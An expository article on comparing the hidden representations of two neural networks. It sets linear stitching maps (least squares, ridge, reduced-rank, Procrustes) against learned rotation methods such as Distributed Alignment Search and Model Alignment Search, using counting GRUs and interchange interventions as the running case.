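# Linear maps as a baseline for aligning the hidden representations of two neural networks, compared with learned rotations

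## What is being compared, and why a linear map comes first

Two neural networks can learn the same task to the same accuracy but compute their answers differently. Each starts training from its own random weights, so neuron 12 in the first network has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the second. A common approach is to train a linear map, which is a matrix, to convert one network's internal activity into activity the other can use, and then check whether the second network still performs its task. A more recent method learns a rotation for each network and exchanges only the part of the activity that encodes one chosen quantity. The linear map is the baseline for judging the rotation method, and in a published comparison on small counting networks the map succeeded in a case where the rotation method failed. Whether this counts for or against the map depends on what the comparison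 is meant to find out.

When two networks have each learned to count, the practical question is whether each keeps a running count internally and whether that count has the same function in both. Someone who has figured out how the first network works can apply that explanation to the second, without starting again, only if the answer to both questions is yes.

### Two counting tasks and the networks trained on them

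Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to read some number of tokens (the symbols that make up a sequence) and then produce the same number. Each sequence consists of a start token B, between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, a trigger token T, an equal number of response tokens, and an end token E. The Multi-Object task randomly mixes three types of demonstration token, so a sequence for the quantity two might be B D3 D1 T R R E. In the Same-Object task, a single token type C serves as both demonstration and response, so the sequence for two is B C C T C C E. Neither task has tokens that name numbers. The quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 were left out of training, which let the researchers check that the networks had learned to count rather than memorised the training lengths.

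The quantity of interest, Count, is the number of demonstration tokens so far minus the number of response tokens so far. After B D D the Count is 2, and after B D D D T R it is also 2. A program can solve the task by tracking Count and a second variable, Phase, which records whether the trigger has appeared. It adds one to Count for each demonstration token, subtracts one for each response token, and stops at zero. Grant and colleagues call this the Up-Down program. They also describe an Up-Up program, which keeps separate tallies of demonstrations and responses and stops when they match. The two programs produce identical output on every sequence, so accuracy tests cannot show which of them a network resembles.

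Most of the networks discussed here are gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A GRU reads one token at a time and carries a single vector forward:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = g(h_{t+1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token, $f$ is the recurrent step, and $g$ is a small feed-forward network that predicts the next token. The hidden state $h$ is a vector of 128 numbers in these networks. Anything the GRU uses about the past must pass through $h$, so an experimenter who replaces $h$ replaces the GRU's whole memory. Two-layer transformers trained on the Multi-Object task don't have this property. When Grant and colleagues overwrote a transformer's most recent hidden state with one from another sequence, it continued the original sequence in 96.4 percent of trials, because it recomputes the quantity from the earlier tokens at every step.

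The GRUs trained on the two tasks already look different in a plot of the two directions along which their hidden states vary most. In a Multi-Object GRU, the state moves along a line during the demonstration, jumps sideways at the trigger, and moves back along a parallel line during the response. In a Same-Object GRU, the trigger returns the state to the start of the parallel line, where it moves in the same direction as before, at a pace that depends on the quantity. Two directions out of 128 are weak evidence, but the Same-Object GRU's trajectory fits neither the Up-Down nor the Up-Up program.

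### Moving one variable and leaving the rest

Identifying causes in a network requires intervening on it, because pictures alone don't show them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that sets its value from the others. The Up-Down program is such a model, with Count and Phase as its internal variables. Count is a causal variable of a network if some part of the hidden state plays the role that Count plays in the program, so that changing that part makes the network continue as if Count had changed.

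An interchange intervention tests this directly. The experimenter runs the source model partway through one sequence and saves its hidden state, then runs the target model partway through a different sequence. The experimenter then replaces part of the target's hidden state with the same part of the source's and lets the target model continue from there. The source and target can be the same network, which makes it a within-model intervention, or two different networks.

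The program also supplies the right answer. If Count takes the new value and everything else stays as it was, the program fixes what should come next, and this is the counterfactual behaviour. Grant and colleagues give worked cases for the Multi-Object task, three of which look like this (Count in brackets):

| Source so far | Target so far | Target's original continuation | Counterfactual behaviour |
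|---|---|---|---|
| B D2 D1 D1 (3) | B D2 T R (0) | E | R R R E |
| B D2 D1 T R (1) | B D1 D2 D1 T R (2) | R R E | R E |
| B D1 D3 T R R (0) | B D2 (1) | D2 T R R E | D2 T R E |

The top row shows why only part of the hidden state should be moved. The source is still in its demonstration phase, while the target has finished responding and is about to stop. Moving the entire hidden state would transfer Phase as well as Count, and the network would go back to predicting demonstration tokens. Moving only Count should make the network produce three more responses and then stop. In the bottom row, a Count of 0 replaces the target's Count in the middle of its demonstration. After one more demonstration token, the network should respond once instead of twice.

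An intervention can also transfer everything at once, in which case the counterfactual behaviour is whatever would have come next in the source sequence. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025), which extends the rotation method to several networks, calls this the Full setting and treats it separately from transfers of a single variable such as Count. A result in the Full setting is little evidence of whether any one variable can be transferred by itself.

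The score for these interventions is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of held-out interventions after which the network produces the counterfactual behaviour. A trial counts as correct only if every response token and the end token are right, so a network that stops one response too late gets no credit. Demonstration tokens are random and aren't scored. A swap that has no effect still counts as correct when source and target have the same Count. If quantities are uniform from 1 to 20 and stopping points are uniform over demonstration and response tokens, this happens in roughly 8 percent of pairs, so an IIA of 0.1 on Count is close to what swaps with no effect would score.

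A network's behavioural null space consists of the directions along which its hidden state can change without altering any prediction, now or at later steps. For instance, a Multi-Object GRU might keep a trace of which of the three demonstration types it read last, although the correct number of responses doesn't depend on it. If moving the hidden state along the direction of that trace changes no predictions, the direction belongs to the null space. Two hidden states that differ only along such directions produce the same behaviour, even if they are far apart as vectors. A map from one network into another can therefore produce vectors that the target model would never produce by itself, and the target model can still behave perfectly.

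### Decodable, translatable, same causal role

People comparing networks make three different claims that tend to run together.

The weakest claim is that a variable is decodable, meaning that some readout, usually linear, recovers its value from the hidden state. A network that follows the Up-Up program might store its two tallies along two directions of the hidden state. The program has no Count variable, yet a linear readout can recover Count perfectly by subtracting one tally from the other. Setting Count to 5 in such a network isn't a definite change, since many pairs of tallies differ by 5.

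Grant and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a real network, an LSTM (long short-term memory, an older relative of the GRU) with only 20 dimensions. Two neurons visibly rose and fell with Count, but copying the activity of both from one run to another gave an IIA of just 39.9 percent on Count, and the errors followed no pattern such as being off by one. An invertible linear transformation of the same LSTM's whole hidden state isolated a single direction for Count, and swapping along that direction reached 82.6 percent. Count was present and had effects, but it was spread over many neurons, and the two that correlated with it were the wrong place to intervene.

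Another claim is that a hidden state is translatable, meaning that some map carries it into the other network's space well enough for that network to continue correctly. This is a stronger test than decoding because it is causal, with the target network's output depending on the translated state. But it tests the source state and the map together. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image-recognition networks at mismatched depths and found that the join could reach high accuracy even when the sending layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer did in the other. An early receiving layer normally gets early-stage features, which a late layer would not be expected to supply. They hypothesize that the trained join produces an input that differs from what the receiving layer normally gets but leads to similar results. They do not prove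 this, but their result makes it hard to treat a successful translation as evidence that the two networks' representations are the same.

The claim that usually matters is that a variable plays the same causal role in both networks. For this to hold, each hidden state must have a part that can be swapped within either network or between the two, with the counterfactual behaviour following every time. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search, a rotation method that looks for such a part in a single network. On Grant and colleagues' networks, it finds one for Count in the Multi-Object GRUs, with an IIA of about 0.95, but not in the Same-Object GRUs, where IIA is about 0.37. This contrast makes the pair of tasks useful because the Same-Object GRUs count perfectly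 well, yet Count apparently can't be swapped in and out of them using a rotation.

Sharing a causal role is also narrower than translation in one respect, since it concerns one variable and can hold between networks whose hidden states otherwise have little in common. Grant found that Count in Multi-Object GRUs was interchangeable with the number of remaining operations in GRUs trained on strings of additions and subtractions. One would not expect an arithmetic network to be able to use a counting network's full hidden state.

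### Why researchers reach for a linear map

Joining two networks with a trained layer goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They attached the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another and trained a linear "stitching layer" in between. They called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs", after the convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard image classifier of the period. Without a stitching layer, the hybrids got more than 99 percent of images wrong. With one, a hybrid joined after the first convolutional layer had an error of 43 percent, the same as the intact network. Error rose to 50 percent for joins after the fifth layer when both networks had trained on the same collection of images, and to 65 percent when the network supplying the first layers had trained on photographs of places.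 Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed the method into a general experimental tool called model stitching. They kept the stitching layer's capacity very low so that it could align the two representations without improving the model. They then measured the stitching penalty, which is the error of the stitched network minus that of the intact network supplying the later layers.

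Lenc and Vedaldi argue that if the source network's representation is invertible, a perfect map to the target's representation always exists, because one can invert the source network to recover the input and then run the target network on it. The existence of a map therefore shows almost nothing, and what matters is how simple the map can be. A linear map is a sensible limit because the next operation applied to a network's hidden state is usually linear too. If a matrix is enough, the source had the information in roughly the form that the target's next layer could use directly.

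An unrestricted matrix also takes little compute to train, and it gives a permissive baseline for judging stricter methods. A rotation is a linear map that cannot stretch, shrink or discard any direction, whereas an unrestricted matrix can do all three. It can add and subtract directions of the source state and drop any that would interfere with the target. Suppose a matrix maps the hidden state of a Same-Object GRU into another network, which then finishes the count correctly. Both networks may keep a Count, or only the target may keep one, with the matrix computing it from the source state. The target behaves the same in either case, so we can't tell from the map's success whether the source network keeps a Count.

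## Fitting the linear map

The way the experimenter fits the linear map affects how permissive the baseline is. The experimenter first chooses a layer in each network, then pairs up hidden states, centres them, chooses a family of matrices and a training signal, and finally keeps some data back for testing. Most of this is routine, but a careless choice at any step can make two networks look more or less alike than they are.

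### Choosing the layers

A counting GRU has one hidden state per token, so there is no layer to choose, but networks with many layers need a rule for pairing them. When two networks share an architecture, the obvious choice is to pair layers at the same depth. When one is deeper, researchers usually pair layers at the same relative depth, so layer 10 of a 20-layer target goes with layer 15 of a 30-layer source. They can also pair layers that are the same number of layers from the output.

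Another option is to measure the similarity between layers and choose the most similar one. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this without fitting a map. It computes how similar each pair of inputs is in one layer and checks whether the same pairs are similar in the other. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten copies of an image classifier, ResNet-18, from different random starts and checked how often the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. It was 96 percent of the time when they measured similarity by CKA, and 92.5 percent when they used the error of a least-squares map. For a small vision transformer, the figures fell to 35 and 25 percent, so the reliability of this approach depends on the architecture.

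To choose which layers to map between, *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) fixes a layer in one language model and selects the layer in the other whose activations correlate best with it on a small sample. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom et al., 2026) instead learns a weighted mixture of source layers for each target layer. Between language models of comparable size, the learned mixture scored 0.833 on a nearest-neighbour retrieval test, compared with 0.727 for matching layers by relative depth, 0.716 for matching them by distance from the output, and 0.544 for a fixed mixture weighted by CKA. All four versions also included a small nonlinear network, so the gain may be different for a linear map alone. A mixture is awkward for causal experiments, because the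 target's input no longer comes from a single hidden state of the source.

### Pairing hidden states

Fitting the linear map requires pairs of hidden states that should correspond. These usually come from running both networks on the same input and recording each one's state at the same position. In a convolutional network, every location in the image supplies a pair, so a few hundred images can give many thousands of pairs.

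Networks trained on different tasks may have no inputs in common. For example, a Same-Object GRU receives B C C T where a Multi-Object GRU receives B D3 D1 T. One can pair their hidden states by position or by the values of the causal variables. For the activation-fitted baseline, Grant pairs each source state with a recorded target state that has the variable values the intervention should produce. Many target states share those values, so a map fitted with squared error outputs roughly their average and mostly loses anything that varies among them, such as a trace of the last demonstration type.

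Language models pose a different problem because each has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. One tokeniser may keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9". *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) matches each target token to the source token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, to the next source token to end. If only the target tokeniser splits the year, this method pairs both the target's state for "198" and its state for "9" with the source's state for "1989". In the first pair, the source state already reflects the final "9", which the target has not yet reached.

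*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a stricter rule, keeping only the boundaries that both tokenisers share. This drops "198" and keeps the pair ending in "9". *SharedSAE* (2026) applies a similar rule to four models at once. Each time all four have covered the same stretch of text, it keeps each model's state at the last token, which retains 91 to 93 percent of tokens. Sudakov and colleagues use only the final token of each prompt because it is the only position whose state can draw on the whole prompt, but this yields just one pair of states per layer from each prompt. Chen and colleagues avoid the issue by comparing only models with the same tokeniser.

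It also helps to check the first token's hidden state before fitting the map. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging hidden states over all tokens gave nearly any two words a cosine similarity close to 1.000, because one very large early activation dominated the average. Dropping position 0 fixed this. A least-squares fit can have the same problem, since squared error gives the most weight to the longest vectors.

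Paired examples aren't always necessary. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) rotate one network's hidden states onto the other's without knowing which states correspond. They used this method and an orthogonal map fitted to 1,024 known pairs to join image classifiers trained on the same data. The paired fit was 96.8 percent accurate on MNIST (handwritten digits), 73.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 34.5 percent on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The unpaired method came within a percentage point on the first two and was about three points lower on the third. However, it took 50 restarts, and someone comparing two counting networks can generate as many pairs as they like.

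### Centring and the offset

Put the source states in the rows of a matrix $A$, with $n$ rows and $d_S$ columns, and the matching target states in the rows of $B$, with $n$ rows and $d_T$ columns. A linear map sends zero to zero, so it cannot pick up a cloud of points and set it down somewhere else. An affine map can, because it adds an offset $c$:

$$\hat b_i = a_i M + c, \qquad c = \bar b - \bar a M$$

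Here $a_i$ is a source state, $\hat b_i$ is the predicted target state, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages over the training pairs. For an ordinary least-squares fit, subtracting the averages, solving for $M$ and then computing $c$ gives the same $M$ and $c$ as solving for them together. From here on, $A$ and $B$ are centred.

Without the offset, the mapped states may be correctly arranged relative to one another but lie in the wrong region of the target's space, where a later nonlinear layer can produce quite different outputs. Most practical maps between networks are therefore affine, although people call them linear.

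### The matrix families

*Least squares* allows any matrix at all and minimises the total squared distance to the target states:

$$M_{LS} = \arg\min_M \|AM - B\|_F^2 = A^{+}B$$

The subscript $F$ indicates a sum over the squares of all entries, and $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which equals $(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$ when the columns of $A$ are linearly independent. For two 128-dimensional GRUs, $M$ has 16,384 free entries. If there are fewer independent pairs than source dimensions, $M$ can fit any targets exactly, including random ones, so a perfect fit on a training set that small is not evidence that the two networks' representations are linearly related.

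*Ridge regression* adds a penalty on large entries:

$$M_\lambda = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top B$$

The penalty matters most along directions where the source states barely vary. If $\sigma$ is the singular value of $A$ for some direction (the square root of the total squared variation along it), ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficients there by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. The hidden states of a counting GRU vary mostly along a few directions, and noise can lead plain least squares to assign very large coefficients to the rest. Gorbett and Jana used $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ with 4,000 training examples. This value doesn't carry over to other networks, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations.

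*Reduced-rank regression* limits the map to $k$ independent directions. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, give the solution. Take the singular value decomposition of the fitted values, $AM_{LS} = USV^\top$, keep the first $k$ columns of $V$, and set

$$M_k = M_{LS}V_kV_k^\top$$

A map restricted to rank $k$ keeps the $k$ directions of the target space that account for most of the fitted variance. If a low-rank map still works, its rank is an upper bound on the number of dimensions the transfer requires.

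The *Procrustes map* permits only an orthogonal matrix $R$, usually with one overall scale $s$. Expanding the squared distance shows how to find it:

$$\|sAR - B\|_F^2 = s^2\|A\|_F^2 - 2s\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top A^\top B) + \|B\|_F^2$$

An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so $R$ appears only in the middle term, and the best $R$ is the one that makes the trace largest. If $A^\top B = U\Sigma V^\top$ is a singular value decomposition, then

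$$R = UV^\top, \qquad s = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\|A\|_F^2}$$

The scale lets maps in this family resize all the states by the same factor, but they still can't stretch them more in some directions than in others. Between two 128-dimensional networks, such a map has 8,128 degrees of freedom plus the scale, about half as many as a least-squares map.

When the widths differ, the unrestricted formulas still work, with a rectangular $M$. If the source is narrower, the mapped states fill at most $d_S$ of the target's $d_T$ dimensions. Chen and colleagues encountered this limit when they transferred features from small language models to larger ones. If the source is wider, the map must discard at least $d_S - d_T$ directions. The Procrustes solution still holds for a narrower source. With a wider source, the length of $AR$ depends on which directions $R$ keeps, so the formula is no longer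 guaranteed to give the best fit. A common remedy is to pad the target states with zeros up to the source's width and solve the square problem, which penalises any part of the mapped states that falls in the padding.

### A worked example

Take four source points in the plane, (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), and let the corresponding target points be (0,2), (−1,0), (0,−2) and (1,0). Both sets already have an average of zero. The target looks like the source after a quarter turn, but with one axis twice as long as the other. The relevant matrices are

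$$A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^\top B = \begin{pmatrix}0&4\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{LS} = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Least squares sends (1,0) to (0,2) and (0,1) to (−1,0), and the other two points follow by symmetry, so the fit is exact. For the Procrustes map, the singular values of $A^\top B$ are 4 and 2, and $UV^\top$ is a quarter turn anticlockwise. The best scale is the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the source points, or 6/4 = 1.5. Each mapped point is 0.5 away from its target, for a total squared error of 1. Csiszárik and colleagues define the share explained, $R^2$, as one minus the squared error divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the target points. That sum is 10, so $R^2$ is 90 percent.

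| Family | (1,0) goes to | (0,1) goes to | Squared length explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) | 100% |
| Ridge, λ = 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0) | 75% |
| Rank 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 80% |
| Rotation, no scale | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 80% |
| Rotation with scale 1.5 | (0, 1.5) | (−1.5, 0) | 90% |

Least squares always scores at least as high as the other methods on the data used for fitting, because its family of maps includes all of theirs. A gap of ten points between it and the scaled rotation shows that the two spaces differ by some uneven stretching, but not whether the stretching affects what either network computes.

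The score also depends on centring. Suppose every target point moved ten units to the right and the data were not centred before scoring. The total squared length of the target points would be 410, and a map that sent every source point to the target average would explain 400 of it, or 98 percent, while carrying no information about how the target points differ.

### Two training signals

So far the target's hidden states have served as the training signal. The activation-fitted map minimises

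$$L_{act}(M,c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|a_iM + c - b_i\|^2$$

The target network does not run at all during this fit once someone has recorded its states. The behaviour-trained map instead inserts the mapped state into the target, lets the target run on, and scores the output:

$$L_{beh}(M,c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(g(a_iM + c),\, y_i\big)$$

$g$ is the target's frozen later layers, $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, and $y_i$ is the desired output. In a GRU, $g$ covers all the remaining time steps, and the loss is summed over every scored token. There is no closed-form solution, so $M$ and $c$ have to be trained by gradient descent. Gradients flow back through $g$, but only $M$ and $c$ change. This takes a lot of compute in a large model, which is why Chen and colleagues chose squared error over next-token loss.

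The desired output can be the correct label, the target's own output on the same input, or, as in Grant, the source network's behaviour from that point on.

In the worked example, fitting activations and training on behaviour can produce very different maps. If the target's later layers depend only on the first coordinate, the behavioural loss does not depend on the second column of $M$, so infinitely many matrices are equally good. If the map is also restricted to rank 1, the activation fit keeps the longer axis and explains 80 percent of the squared length, but it sets the first coordinate to zero for every input, so the output never changes. Behavioural training would keep the other axis, which explains only 20 percent of the squared length but gets every output right.

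Csiszárik and colleagues ran the early systematic comparison of the two signals, on convolutional image classifiers. They joined pairs of networks at the same layer, where both networks had the same architecture but different random starts. The architectures were Tiny-10 (a simple ten-layer network) and ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1, trained to label 40 attributes of celebrity faces. They scored each hybrid by its accuracy relative to the intact target network.

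Behaviour-trained maps clearly performed best. On ResNet-20 they recovered nearly all of the target's accuracy at most layers, and the worst join, after the first convolutional layer, still reached 80 percent of it. Least-squares maps did well at nearly every layer of Tiny-10 and through the middle of ResNet-20, but accuracy collapsed at several other layers. At later layers, the Procrustes map was as accurate as unrestricted least squares, which suggests that forbidding uneven stretching, as rotation methods do, did little to reduce accuracy there.

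The gap between behavioural training and activation fitting widened when the researchers restricted the matrix. At ranks 4, 8 and 16 in Tiny-10, behavioural training beat the reduced-rank solution, and the researchers concluded that the directions with the most variance don't necessarily carry the most useful information. When they pushed most of the matrix's entries to zero, the activation-fitted map's accuracy fell sharply at around 80 to 90 percent sparsity, while behavioural training still produced a workable map.

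They also tracked how closely the mapped states resembled the target's own during behavioural training. $R^2$ fell along with cross-entropy. Some fall in $R^2$ was inevitable, because training began from the least-squares solution, which maximises it. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that similarity can fall without hurting performance. They joined a network to itself through a matrix that started as the identity, then trained the matrix to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7, while accuracy barely changed. For comparison, CKA between mapped and native states averaged 0.92 across separately trained ResNets.

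Their most practical finding is that training works more reliably from a least-squares solution than from a random matrix. They trained the same join from 50 of each, and some of the random starts got stuck at poor accuracy, while the least-squares starts did well consistently. A failed behaviour-trained map is therefore weak evidence that no good map exists, unless the experimenter has tried a least-squares start.

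Later work has made the activation-fitted map look better than these accuracy figures suggest. Balogh and Jelasity found that behaviour-trained maps often put the target into states outside its normal range, while activation-fitted maps tend to stay within it when they succeed. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a signal in between, functional latent alignment. It compares the target's activity with and without the mapped state at the join and at every later layer up to the one before the output:

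$$L_{FLA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} w_l\,\frac{\|\hat t_{i,l} - t_{i,l}\|}{\|t_{i,l}\|}$$

The mapped state enters a $k$-layer target at layer $j$. $t_{i,l}$ is the target's own state at layer $l$, $\hat t_{i,l}$ is its state at that layer after the mapped state has entered, and the weights $w_l$ sum to one. The first term is essentially the activation fit. The later terms exclude any error that the intervening layers remove, so mistakes with no effect downstream add less to the loss.

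On ResNet-18 classifiers, functional latent alignment and training on the target's outputs produced hybrids that agreed with the target about equally well, and the plain activation fit generally did worse. Output training failed in two cases, both with an ordinary network as the target and training images altered to cause errors. Across architectures, Athanasiadis and colleagues found that no method was clearly best. They also report that training on correct labels and training on the target's outputs can give different results, whereas Csiszárik and colleagues had found the two highly correlated, so it is safer to state which one was used.

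Grant's comparison with the rotation method includes one activation-fitted baseline, Latent Stitch, and one behaviour-trained baseline, Stitch. Both are scaled orthogonal matrices, so in this comparison the linear map is no more able to stretch individual directions than the rotations are. Its extra freedom comes from training in only one direction between the networks and from replacing the target's whole hidden state. This freedom is considerable. Between Multi-Object GRUs, a behaviour-trained map of rank 2 gave nearly perfect IIA, while the rotation methods could compress the same behaviour to about four dimensions. An unrestricted affine map would be an even more permissive baseline, so a study that uses one may not reproduce Grant's figures exactly.

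### Holding out data

Training and test data should be split by whole sequences. Neighbouring states from one sequence are often near-duplicates, so a random split over positions would put near-copies of the training pairs into the test set. For the counting networks, it also makes sense to hold out entire quantities. If a map fitted without any sequences of length 9 still transfers a count of 9 correctly, it has captured something about how the states are laid out, not just a list of matching points.

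The ridge penalty, the rank and the layer pair can all be overfit, so they need a separate validation set. Sudakov and colleagues divide 1,030 training conversations into training and validation parts, tune each pair of models on the validation part, and report results on 300 separate prompts. The ranking of the matrix families can reverse on held-out data, with a Procrustes map beating least squares when training pairs are scarce, and $R^2$ can fall below zero. A map fitted to activations also needs a behavioural test on the held-out sequences, because an error with a small squared length can still lie along the direction that determines when the target model stops counting.

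## Learning rotations by swapping parts of hidden states

A rotation method can swap a variable only after finding the part of the hidden state that encodes it, and that part rarely corresponds to particular neurons.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It rotates the input by 20 degrees to get two hidden values and outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. On the input (0, 1), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94. Suppose an experimenter replaces the first with 0.60, its value on (1, 1). If the first hidden unit represented the first input, the network would now behave as if its input were (1, 1) and output "true". But the sum is 1.54, so it outputs "false". If the experimenter instead rotates the hidden states for (0, 1) and (1, 1) back by 20 degrees,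 replaces the first coordinate of the former with that of the latter, and rotates the result forward again, the network outputs "true", because it represents the two inputs separately but not in separate neurons.

Earlier causal methods tested groups of neurons one after another. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing every set of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. Learning a rotation by gradient descent took them 502 seconds.

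### Distributed Alignment Search, step by step

To run DAS, the experimenter needs a trained network, a program that might describe it, a layer to intervene on, and a number $k$ of directions to give the variable. For Count in a Multi-Object GRU, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a source sequence and a target sequence, and stop each at a random point, say B D2 D1 D1 and B D2 T R.
2. Use the Up-Down program to work out the counterfactual behaviour, here R R R E.
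3. Run the network on both sequences and record the two hidden states.
4. Multiply both states by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$.
5. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated target state with those of the rotated source state.
6. Rotate the result back, put it in place of the target's hidden state, and let the network continue.
7. Compare the output with R R R E and adjust $Q$ to reduce the error.

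Steps 4 to 6 amount to one formula:

$$h^{new} = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Qh^{trg} + D\,Qh^{src}\big)$$

Hidden states are columns here, so matrices multiply them from the left. $Qh^{trg}$ and $Qh^{src}$ are the target and source states in rotated coordinates. $D$ is a diagonal matrix with $k$ ones followed by zeros, so $DQh^{src}$ keeps the source's first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, while $(I-D)Qh^{trg}$ keeps the target's other coordinates. The sum is a complete rotated state, and $Q^{-1}$ maps it back to the network's original coordinates. If $k$ is zero, the formula returns the target state, and if $k$ is the full width, it returns the source state, so the choice of rotation matters only for values of $k$ in between.

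When a program has several variables, each has its own block of coordinates. For example, the first block might hold Count and the second Phase. The remaining coordinates hold everything else, including the behavioural null space.

The loss has the same form as for a behaviour-trained map:

$$L_{DAS}(Q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\ell\big(g(h^{new}_m),\, y_m\big)$$

The desired output $y_m$ is now the counterfactual behaviour for intervention $m$, and training changes only $Q$. If training also changed the network's weights, it might create a swappable Count in a network that had none.

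Gradient descent doesn't choose the layer or $k$. If $k$ is too small, the swap leaves part of the variable's old value in the target, while a large $k$ may bring in other information. Geiger and colleagues varied $k$ in a network that reads two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their program has two intermediate variables, one for each pair, which record whether the pair matches. They trained the rotation on 640,000 examples, some swapping one variable and some swapping both. In a 16-unit layer, IIA was 0.88 with 1 direction per variable, 0.97 with 2 and 1.00 with 8. Swapping the activity of actual neurons reached 0.73 at best. The DAS figures are the best of three runs and come from the training examples, so they are probably a little high.

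*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids the manual search over $k$ by learning the boundaries between blocks of coordinates during training. Each rotated coordinate starts as a blend of source and target values, in proportions set by the boundaries. The blend gradually sharpens until nearly every coordinate comes from only one of the two. In his extension of DAS to several networks, Grant chooses $k$ by hand.

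### Model Alignment Search: one rotation per network

DAS swaps values between two runs of one network. For swaps between networks, their rotated coordinates have to agree, so that a 5 in the Count block of one means the same as a 5 in the Count block of the other. MAS learns a matrix for each network, $Q_i = a_iU_i$, where $U_i$ is orthogonal and $a_i$ is a single scale factor. A swap from network $j$ into network $i$ is then

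$$h_i^{new} = Q_i^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_ih_i^{trg} + D\,Q_jh_j^{src}\big)$$

The source state passes through its own network's matrix, and the combined state passes through the inverse of the target network's matrix. When $i = j$, this is the DAS formula, and the scale cancels. Between networks, only the ratio $a_j/a_i$ matters, because it converts one network's units of Count into the other's. Swaps in the opposite direction use the inverse ratio, so a single number has to fit both directions.

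For a small example, suppose two networks each have two hidden units. Network 1 codes the count along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and some nuisance quantity along (−0.8, 0.6). Network 2 uses its first axis for the count and its second for the nuisance quantity. With both scales equal to 1 and $k = 1$, the matrices are

$$Q_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

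In one example, the source state in network 1 is (1.4, 5.2). Its count is 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 5.2 = 5, and its nuisance value is −0.8 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 5.2 = 2, so the rotated state is (5, 2). The target state in network 2 is (3, 7). Swapping only the first coordinate gives (5, 7), which has the source's count and the target's nuisance value. Replacing the whole vector gives (5, 2), which also overwrites the target's nuisance value.

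If the second coordinate has no effect on network 2, the two results lead to the same output. The difference matters when the coordinate does have an effect, for instance because it helps to encode Phase. A whole-vector map then has to produce a suitable second coordinate, while the subspace swap keeps the target's own value.

The same matrices serve for swaps in every direction:

| Swap | Source state (count, nuisance) | Target state (count, nuisance) | Result (count, nuisance) |
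|---|---|---|---|
| 1 into 2 | (1.4, 5.2): 5, 2 | (3, 7): 3, 7 | (5, 7): 5, 7 |
| 2 into 1 | (3, 7): 3, 7 | (1.4, 5.2): 5, 2 | (0.2, 3.6): 3, 2 |
| 1 into 1 | (1.4, 5.2): 5, 2 | (0.6, 0.8): 1, 0 | (3, 4): 5, 0 |
| 2 into 2 | (3, 7): 3, 7 | (1, 4): 1, 4 | (3, 4): 3, 4 |

The state (3, 4) appears twice in the last column, representing a count of 5 in network 1's coordinates and 3 in network 2's. Copying raw activations from one network to the other would ignore this difference.

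Even in the Full setting, MAS swaps only $k$ coordinates and leaves the target's other coordinates unchanged. The aim is to transfer all the activity that affects behaviour, which may be much less than the whole hidden state.

### Why the loss includes swaps within each network

For two networks, MAS averages the loss over all four source-target pairings:

$$L_{MAS} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}L_{j\to i}$$

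$L_{j\to i}$ is the cross-entropy between the counterfactual behaviour and network $i$'s behaviour after a swap from network $j$. The pairings with $i = j$ are within-model interventions, which Grant calls crucial even though the aim is to compare different networks.

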